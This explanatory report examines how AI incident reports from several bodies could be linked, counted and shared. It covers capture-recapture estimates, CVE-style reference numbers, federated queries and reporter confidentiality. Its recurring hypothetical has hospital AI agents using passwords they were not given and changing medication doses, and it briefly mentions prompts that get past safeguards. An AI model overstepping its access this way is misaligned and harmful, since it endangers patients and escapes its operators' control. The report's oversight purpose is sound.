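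With the title and full description, the best model included the correct incident in its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time, compared with 77.2% with the title alone. An older method that looks for matching words did so 58.4% of the time, even with the full text.

That test mixed old and new reports. When Russo and colleagues instead trained the model on reports in the order they arrived, accuracy fell to 88.3% at one stage before reaching 95.3% with the full training set.

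These results are good enough to save an editor time, but they don't show that software could do the job alone. Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the researchers did not measure whether the software could recognise a new one. That decision determines whether a report adds to the count. The software also used only the text, not other information such as the source.

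Confidential reports about the same incident would probably be harder to link than news stories. News stories usually name the company and the place, but a body removes those details from a confidential report to protect the person who made it.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Two incomplete collections can give a rough idea of how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one holds 120 incidents, another holds 80, and 24 appear in both. The larger collection therefore contains 30% of the incidents in the smaller one. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there are 400 in total:

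120 × 80 / 24 = 400

Together the collections hold 176 different incidents (120 + 80 − 24), so about 224 are in neither. This method is called *capture-recapture* because biologists use it to count animals they catch, mark and release. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses overlaps between reporting systems in a similar way to estimate deaths that none of them recorded.

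The simple formula depends on four assumptions:

- Both collections cover the same kinds of event over the same period.
- An incident's presence in one collection doesn't affect its chance of being in the other.
- Each collection is equally likely to include any incident.
- Whoever compares the collections identifies every match correctly.

AI reports are likely to break all four. AIID and AIAAIC have different scopes and share material. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of AIID's incidents. Suppose that 12 of the 24 shared incidents in the example were in the smaller collection only because its editors had copied them from the larger one. Without those copies, the estimate would be 680 (120 × 68 / 12).

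Both databases also rely heavily on the news. Incidents that journalists never hear about are unlikely to enter either one, so the estimate leaves out most of them and is too low. Missed matches make the estimate too high; if software found only 16 of the 24 matches, it would rise to 600.

Reports to confidential bodies may have almost no overlap, because a hospital that has chosen one body has little reason to report to another. If two incidents were shared instead of 24, the estimate would be 4,800, and if none were shared, the formula would give no estimate.

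Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a three-source version of the method on AI agents' logs, for which the true number of actions was known. Theodoro deleted some entries and estimated the total from the overlaps between three logs. When exact identifiers linked the entries, the estimated range contained the true number about 95% of the time in both test environments. Matching entries by what they described instead lowered this to 89% in one environment and 40% in the other.

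Uneven losses were even more damaging. One log could not record certain actions at all. When the other logs lost those actions a fifth more often than other actions, the range contained the true value only 19% of the time, and the results gave no sign of the error. A regulator could use such an estimate to show that many incidents go unreported, but not to judge whether a new safety rule has reduced them.

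### Common fields and reference numbers

The simplest way to make reports comparable is for all the bodies to ask some of the same questions. In 2025, the OECD published a common framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. Sidhu and colleagues compared this framework with a European Commission template and a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

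The Commission, the OECD and CSET all ask when the incident happened and what harm it did, but they ask for different details about the AI system. The Commission identifies the product by its database number, serial number and software version. The OECD asks more about how people were using the system, how autonomously it acted and whether several systems interacted. CSET asks for technical documents, such as the developer's published description of the model.

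A minimum set of fields could combine the exact product and version from the Commission's form with the OECD's questions about use. Reports on AI agents may also need a field for how the failure happened. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), neither AIM nor AIAAIC explicitly records this for agents. To connect the eight hospitals' reports, a form would need a field for how each agent got its password.

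Bodies also have to fill in the fields in the same way. The Commission's template asks for an incident's start, end and detection dates but does not formally define them. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the date a database listed for an incident was typically 117 days after the harm began. If one body used the start date and another the listing date, software that looked for matching reports dated within 45 days of each other would probably miss more than half of them. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters could mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

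A shared reference number is more reliable than matching reports by their descriptions. The first body to hear about the dosage change could issue a number, which the hospital, Larkfield and the installer would quote in all their reports to prevent double counting. The separate incidents at the eight hospitals would each have their own number, so the bodies would also need a number for the underlying flaw to show that the incidents had the same cause.

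### How the CVE system numbers software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives publicly known software flaws identifiers made up of a year and a serial number. Before it began in 1999, security companies often used different names for the same flaw, so their customers couldn't easily tell whether two warnings were about the same one. MITRE, the non-profit that operates ASIAS, runs the programme with funding from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

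More than 400 organisations around the world, many of them software companies, can issue CVE numbers. They follow common rules:

- Each organisation has a defined scope. Microsoft, for example, numbers flaws in its own products, and other organisations cover products that have no issuer of their own.
- Issuers reserve their numbers through a central system, so two of them cannot give the same number to different flaws.
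- Flaws that developers can fix independently normally get separate numbers.
- If two issuers number the same flaw, they keep one number and mark the other as rejected. The rejected record stays visible and normally directs readers to the one that replaced it.

A software company may be reluctant to admit a flaw in its own product. A researcher who thinks the company has wrongly refused to number a flaw can appeal to the organisation that supervises the company. An AI version of the numbering system would need a similar right of appeal if developers numbered flaws in their own models.

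Deciding what counts as one flaw would be harder for AI than for ordinary software. A programmer can often find the faulty lines of code and correct them, but retraining a model may change many behaviours at once. A prompt that gets round one company's safeguards may also work on another's model for a different reason. The designated bodies could start with flaws that are easier to define, such as an agent using passwords it was not given, and split a flaw's reference number in two if investigators later find two causes.

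The CVE programme also shows the risk of relying on one funder. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last minute. Some members of the programme's board also announced a non-profit foundation to make the programme less dependent on a single government. The programme was vulnerable despite having hundreds of issuers, because they all used the same central service.

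In June 2026, DiMolfetta reported a plan to write CISA's role in a cyber vulnerability programme into law through the annual US defence bill (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). In August, officials warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

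The number of flaws is also growing quickly, which makes it harder to keep the records accurate. In September, CISA released a plan to improve the records, with four dimensions of quality (gHale, 2026, *Change on Horizon for CVE Program*). *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because the plan did not deal with how records identify the affected software. CISA also had not released baseline figures, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether the records improve.

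### Pooling the records or sending out questions

Reference numbers connect records, but someone still has to look for patterns across the records. One option is to pool them in a shared repository, like the EU's central aviation database. Analysts can then search all the records at once and may notice a pattern nobody had thought to look for. However, one leak could expose every reporter, and bodies may hold back their records, as most patient safety organisations did.

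The other option is a *federated query*, in which a coordinator sends the same question to every body, such as how many reports since June involve an agent that used a password it found in a file. Each body searches its own records and returns only the number. If each of the four bodies returns two, the coordinator knows there are eight reports, enough for a warning, without having seen any of them.

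The US Food and Drug Administration studies the safety of medicines through its Sentinel system. Health insurers and other organisations keep patient data in a common format, run the agency's queries on their own computers and mostly return summary results.

Federated queries can only find patterns in incident reports that the coordinator asks about, and nobody may think to ask about passwords until the harm is widespread. A simple total also counts an incident twice if a hospital reported it to two bodies. The bodies could avoid this by returning incident numbers in coded form, but only if the hospital gave both the same number.

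Small counts can also identify people. If a body reports one incident at a frontier developer, the company's managers may be able to guess who reported it. Statistical agencies often protect privacy by hiding any count below five. If the four bodies did this, each would answer "fewer than five", and the coordinator would miss the pattern again.

The bodies could instead reveal only the total. The health body picks a secret random number, say 731, adds its own two reports and passes 733 to the security body. The security body adds its two and passes on 735, and the remaining bodies add theirs in turn, bringing the figure to 739. The health body then subtracts 731 and announces that there are eight reports. None of the bodies learns another's count unless two of them compare the figures they handled.

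### Sending one report to several authorities

Reference numbers and queries help the bodies, but the hospital may still have to fill in several forms. A *single entry point* is one website or office that takes a report and forwards it to every authority entitled to receive it. Unlike a shared repository, it doesn't have to keep or analyse the reports.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reporting digital incidents, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies could use it to file the reports required by EU laws on cybersecurity, personal data, finance, digital identity and critical infrastructure. The proposal would also give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach of personal data. The proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

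The Commission's list did not include incident reports under the AI Act. The Act already has two separate reporting channels, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that no authority is required to combine the reports from the two. If the hospital's agent also exposed patients' records, the data breach could be reported through the new entry point, while reports under the AI Act would be filed separately.

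Reports of cyberattacks in the United States are similarly split among agencies. In 2023 a federal council counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies, and recommended common definitions, deadlines and forms. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. A company will be exempt if it has already given substantially similar information to another agency within a similar time, and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. CISA missed the law's October 2025 deadline for issuing the detailed rules.

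In 2024, CSET proposed a broader arrangement that would gather AI incident data from every sector. AI companies would have to report certain incidents to an independent organisation, and other people could report voluntarily.

A single entry point saves time, but the legal requirements still differ. If one authority requires a report within 72 hours and another within 15 days, the company has to meet the shorter deadline or file in stages. The form also has to collect everything any of the authorities needs, so a badly designed one could take longer to complete than two short ones. If the website fails during a widespread attack, nobody can report unless there is another route.

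### Linking reports without exposing the people who file them

The details that show whether two reports concern the same event, such as the hospital's name, the date and the software version, can also reveal who filed them. Nobody can link the reports if a body removes these details, but people may stop reporting if it keeps them.

NASA can link reports of the same event because its analysts group them before removing the names. Several AI bodies could do the same through one trusted intermediary that has no power to punish. It would receive the identifying details, give reports of the same incident a common number, and then delete the details. A report that arrived months later might then be impossible to link, so the intermediary would have to weigh the benefit of keeping the details longer against the risk of a leak.

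Removing names may not be enough to hide people's identities. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that people can sometimes recover sensitive information from data without names. Suppose a newspaper names the hospital where an AI agent changed a dose, and a confidential report describes an unnamed pharmacist who had ignored two earlier alerts. Once someone links the two, the pharmacist's manager may know who it was.

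One safeguard is to let reports flow in only one direction. Analysts at a confidential body could read news stories and compulsory reports, but regulators would receive only the combined findings, not the confidential reports. Every body that received a record would also have to honor the protection promised to its reporter. Otherwise, a body that offered strong confidentiality could break its promise by joining the network.

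### Who must act on an urgent report

Some reports need action before anyone has found a pattern. Suppose a nurse reports late on a Friday that an agent is still changing doses and that other hospitals use the same version. The body that receives the report may have no power over hospitals or Larkfield, and if it only forwarded the report to four others, nobody would be clearly responsible.

A clear rule would make the first body responsible until a named authority confirms that it has taken over. That authority needs staff on duty at weekends and the power to stop the agent or order a warning. Only that authority should issue official instructions, because hospitals could lose time if one body told them to switch the agent off and another told them to install an update.

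CISA keeps a separate list of software flaws that attackers are already using, and US civilian federal agencies must fix each one by a set date. A CVE number alone does not oblige anyone to fix a flaw. An AI regulator could likewise set deadlines for fixing the most dangerous numbered flaws.

The nurse's confidentiality may still be at risk. The first body can tell Larkfield what the agent is doing without naming the hospital, but if only three hospitals use that version, the company may work out where the report came from. Reporting bodies should therefore say in advance when they will disclose identifying details, for example if a patient's life is in immediate danger. Those exceptions should be narrow, because the nurse has to decide whether to report before knowing how the body will judge the danger.
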